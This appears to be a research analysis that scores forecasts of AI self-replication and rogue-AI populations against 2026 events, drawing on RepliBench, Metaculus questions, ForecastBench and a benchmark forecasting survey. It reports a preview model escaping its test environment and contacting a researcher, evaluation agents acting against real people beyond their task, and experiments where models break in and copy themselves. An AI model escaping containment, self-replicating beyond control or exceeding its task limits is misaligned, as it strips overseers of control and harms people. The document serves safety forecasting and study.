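In the scenario, a laboratory develops the first model able to replicate over the cloud without human oversight in early 2026. About six months later, a developer releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model, and the first wave of "rogue" AIs begins. Some people deploy the model with too few safeguards, and others deliberately send it out with money and instructions. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by spring 2027.

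Ånestrand counts an AI as rogue if it operates beyond anyone's control, even if it still follows its original instructions. In the forecast for November 2026, 70% of rogue AIs exist to earn money, often for the people who deployed them, and another 20% conduct cyberwarfare with state resources. The forecast therefore depends on people's choices as well as on models' capabilities.

The scenario's summary gives dates without probabilities, so readers can compare the dates with what happened but can't tell how confident Ånestrand was. It also doesn't state the benchmark scores or threshold behind the dates.

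The evidence on the early-2026 date is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 81% in Palisade's test, came out in February 2026. According to Futurism, Anthropic says a preview version of Claude Mythos escaped its closed test environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher's phone. METR found that the internal agents it studied in February and March plausibly had both the ability and a motive to start a small rogue deployment. However, in a passage Futurism quotes, METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

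These results support Ånestrand's forecasts for several individual skills. They don't show that any model from early 2026 could get its own weights out, find machines powerful enough to run them, and stay on those machines.

GLM-5.2, the closest match to the open-weight release in the scenario, came out in June 2026, roughly on schedule. It later passed Anthropic's eight-device test, though without copying itself. No wave had become public by early December. In October Anthropic still described small self-replicating models as possibly months away, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

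The closest real events to Ånestrand's wave were accidents during testing. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations around the start of October. The agents in these incidents reached real people or systems while an organisation was running them, whereas Ånestrand's wave requires agents that keep going after nobody can stop them.

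Six months was also a short time to allow between the first capable model and an open-weight equivalent. Ånestrand wrote that open-weight models trail the best released ones by a few months, but a laboratory also has a model for about three months before releasing it. If the open-weight lag after release is six to eight months, a model that existed between January and March 2026 would have an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. With the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tests, the equivalent would arrive between August 2026 and January 2027. The lack of a wave in mid-2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the early-2026 date.

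The figure of 100,000 instances by November looks plainly wrong. In the scenario, governments rush to form teams to track the rogue AIs, and the public briefly panics. Nothing like that had happened by early December. A small population could still exist unnoticed, especially since Ånestrand explains in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* that he expected the first replicators to be fairly unintelligent.

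His forecast of growth from 100,000 in November to a million in April requires 3.3 doublings in five months, or one about every six and a half weeks. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators to double within days, even on cheap devices, so the growth rate is not the implausible part of his forecast.

Slow progress in general capability doesn't explain the miss either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on Ånestrand's blog Forecasting AI Futures, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. AI 2027 has also held up fairly well. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of AI 2027's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Ånestrand's forecast failed at the step from capable models to a large population of copies that keep running, a step that no capability trend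 measures.

### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) predict the date directly. When there were two forecasters, the median was 5 November 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2025 to October 2027. With three forecasters, the estimate was 13 May 2026. One new participant, or a change of mind by one of the first two, was enough to move the estimate by almost six months.

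Metaculus lists no resolution, and the question can stay open until the end of 2065. Whether the estimate was right depends on what "capable" means:

- If copying itself on request to a prepared container is enough, the Fudan models did this in 2024, more than a year before the estimated date.
- If the model also has to break into the target machine, Palisade's paper came out in the same month as the estimate.
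- If it has to obtain its own machines and keep the copies running against opposition, nobody has publicly shown a model doing so.

A second question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, runs to the end of 2029 and has a more concrete test. It resolves yes if credible sources report that an AI system built on a language model or similar has replicated itself onto at least 50 devices. The replication must not rely on continued human control, so an operator may not signal the system to keep spreading, though a victim may click on a link.

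None of the published experiments comes close. Guan and colleagues' worm reached about 20 machines on average, Anthropic's test had eight devices, and Palisade's demonstration made three copies. The researchers had set up or rented all of the machines involved.

*AI Warning Signs*, a market on the betting site Manifold that resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, gave a probability of 82%. If the chance were equal in each of the five years from 2025 to 2029, this would mean 29% a year:

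1 − (1 − 0.82)^(1/5) ≈ 0.29

Under that assumption, there would be a 50% chance of no yes by the end of 2026 and, if none had occurred by then, a 64% chance of one in the following three years. Two years without a yes are therefore no reason to call the 82% forecast wrong. The question can resolve as yes at any time, but it can't resolve as no until 2030. A worm that spread without being discovered would also count as a no.

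### Scoring a forecast without new scores

A forecast of a RepliBench score should be easier to check, because checking only requires running the test. But AISI has published no results from after the third quarter of 2025. The 90% dates from all three curves fitted to the record models have passed, and outsiders still can't tell whether any model met them.

Other tests of newer models can stand in for parts of the benchmark:

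| RepliBench domain | Closest public evidence on newer models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened company network in every completed run | Defenders who respond |
| Obtaining resources | The best agent completed 72.6% of OSWorld's simple computer tasks by the end of 2025 | Earning money, passing identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed a model in 81% of Palisade's runs | Its own weights, a well-defended target |
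| Persistence | METR judged that internal agents could not hide a large rogue deployment in early 2026 | A score, and any model newer than March 2026 |

The first three rows make it very likely that the best models would now score well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68%. But this evidence is too indirect to show whether they would score 85% or 95%, and choosing between the curves depends on that difference.

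The persistence row is the weakest comparison. METR assessed how agents would fare inside a company that was looking for them, while RepliBench tests whether they can build a working control system to a specification. A model could build that system well and still be easy to catch.

For benchmarks with public results, forecasters can compare their predictions with later scores, though how accurate a prediction looks may depend on which models someone happened to test.

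### The 2025 forecasting survey

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error |
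|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

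Four of the five forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Even so, a model scored above 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the December 2026 date that Pimpale and colleagues had projected.

The close result on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. One striking release had led people to expect slightly too much, and a forecaster who starts a trend line from the latest record can make the same mistake.

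The biggest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to replication because it tests breaking into systems. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that many didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Those who gave reasons called the tasks hard and guessed that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores in such a sensitive area. The first of these mistakes is an argument for extrapolation, because a fitted curve doesn't depend on how hard a task looks.

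SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where people expected too much, and the only one with a forecast, 88%, near the top of the scale. Some respondents argued that scores usually climb quickly through the steep part of an S-curve, so they predicted a score close to where they thought the benchmark would level off, at about 90%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the forecast was less than four months too early. That score also exceeded the 87% of problems that all the models together had solved at least once in Epoch AI's own runs, which shows that the set of problems solved so far was a poor guide to the ceiling.

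Errors in log-odds are easier to compare across benchmarks than errors in points, and they can be converted into errors in a RepliBench date. The Cybench forecast was too low by 1.03 in log-odds, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high by 0.55. The logistic curve through the RepliBench records rises by 1.117 a year, so an error like the one on Cybench would make a RepliBench date 11 months too late, and an error like the one on SWE-bench would make it six months too early. Applied to the projected 95% date of December 2026, these errors give a range from January 2026 to June 2027. The errors could well be larger, because the survey covered only one year and the RepliBench projection runs 22 months beyond the last score.

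Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, close to the intended 80%. For the total annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

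The question closest to replication was whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for model autonomy, which includes avoiding shutdown, from low to medium. The median probability was 65%, and OpenAI did raise the level. A similar question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Forecasts tied to a company's own replication tests could also become impossible to resolve, now that OpenAI has moved replication to a research category.

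In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, this forecast also already looked clearly too low.

### ForecastBench's straight line

ForecastBench offers a cleaner test because it published a date from a fitted line in advance. The benchmark measures how well language models predict real events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for how hard each question is.

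*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported forecasting scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

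Even with this simple method, the date depended on the starting point. At 0.016 a year, closing the gap of 0.020 takes 15 months. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026, six months earlier than counting from the fitted line. TakeOverBench also starts its projections from the latest record. This is risky if the record is inflated, as it was here, because GPT-4.5 received the market's forecast on questions from prediction markets and mostly copied it.

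In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The separate projections for the two types of question can be checked too:

| Questions | Projected date of parity | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Generated from data series | June 2026 | May 2026 |
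| From prediction markets | March 2026 | July 2026 |

The overall projection was about four months too late, and the market projection was about four months too early. All three results fell well inside their 95% intervals. The projected overall date was later than the other two, probably because no single model led on both types of question.

"Parity" is a slightly easier test than the equal scores that the line projected, because a system passes if its score isn't significantly worse than the superforecasters'. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare them with current systems indirectly, using models that answered some of the same questions as each group. This method becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

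Better scaffolds probably helped bring the date forward. Bastani and colleagues based their projection largely on models with simple prompts and no access to news, and warned that this probably understated what models could do. The leading system in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. On RepliBench too, a line fitted to models tested with little effort to draw out their abilities will tend to give dates that are too late if testers later put in more effort.

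### How far the errors carry over

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores one to two years ahead have more often been too low than too high. This is a reason to expect models to reach a RepliBench threshold somewhat earlier than the fitted curves suggest, but it is weaker than the number of examples implies because the benchmarks mostly measured the same few leading models over the same period. If reasoning models caused faster progress than forecasters expected in 2025, they did so on several benchmarks at once, and those errors together provide little more evidence than a single error would.

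Developers also have more reason to improve their models at fixing software bugs than at the less ordinary tasks in RepliBench, such as fooling an identity check. Epoch AI notes that laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, they don't do the same for RepliBench, so its scores could rise more slowly than those of the benchmarks in the survey.

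The height of the threshold also matters. The large underestimates on Cybench and OSWorld were for scores in the middle of the scale, where S-curves are steep. ForecastBench's line had to reach a human score that was far from perfect, so it never came near the top of the scale, where a straight line must fail. SWE-bench Verified is the best comparison for a threshold of 90% or 95%. Its forecast was too high, although models reached the predicted score within months.

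The record of forecasts about replication outside a test is much smaller, and it gives no reason to move the date earlier. Ånestrand expected too much too soon, and the other questions either remain open or depend on the definition of the event. The same forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well, but their revenue and public-concern forecasts missed in opposite directions. An error in a benchmark forecast can't simply be applied to replication outside a test, which also depends on defenders and on people willing to release the copies.
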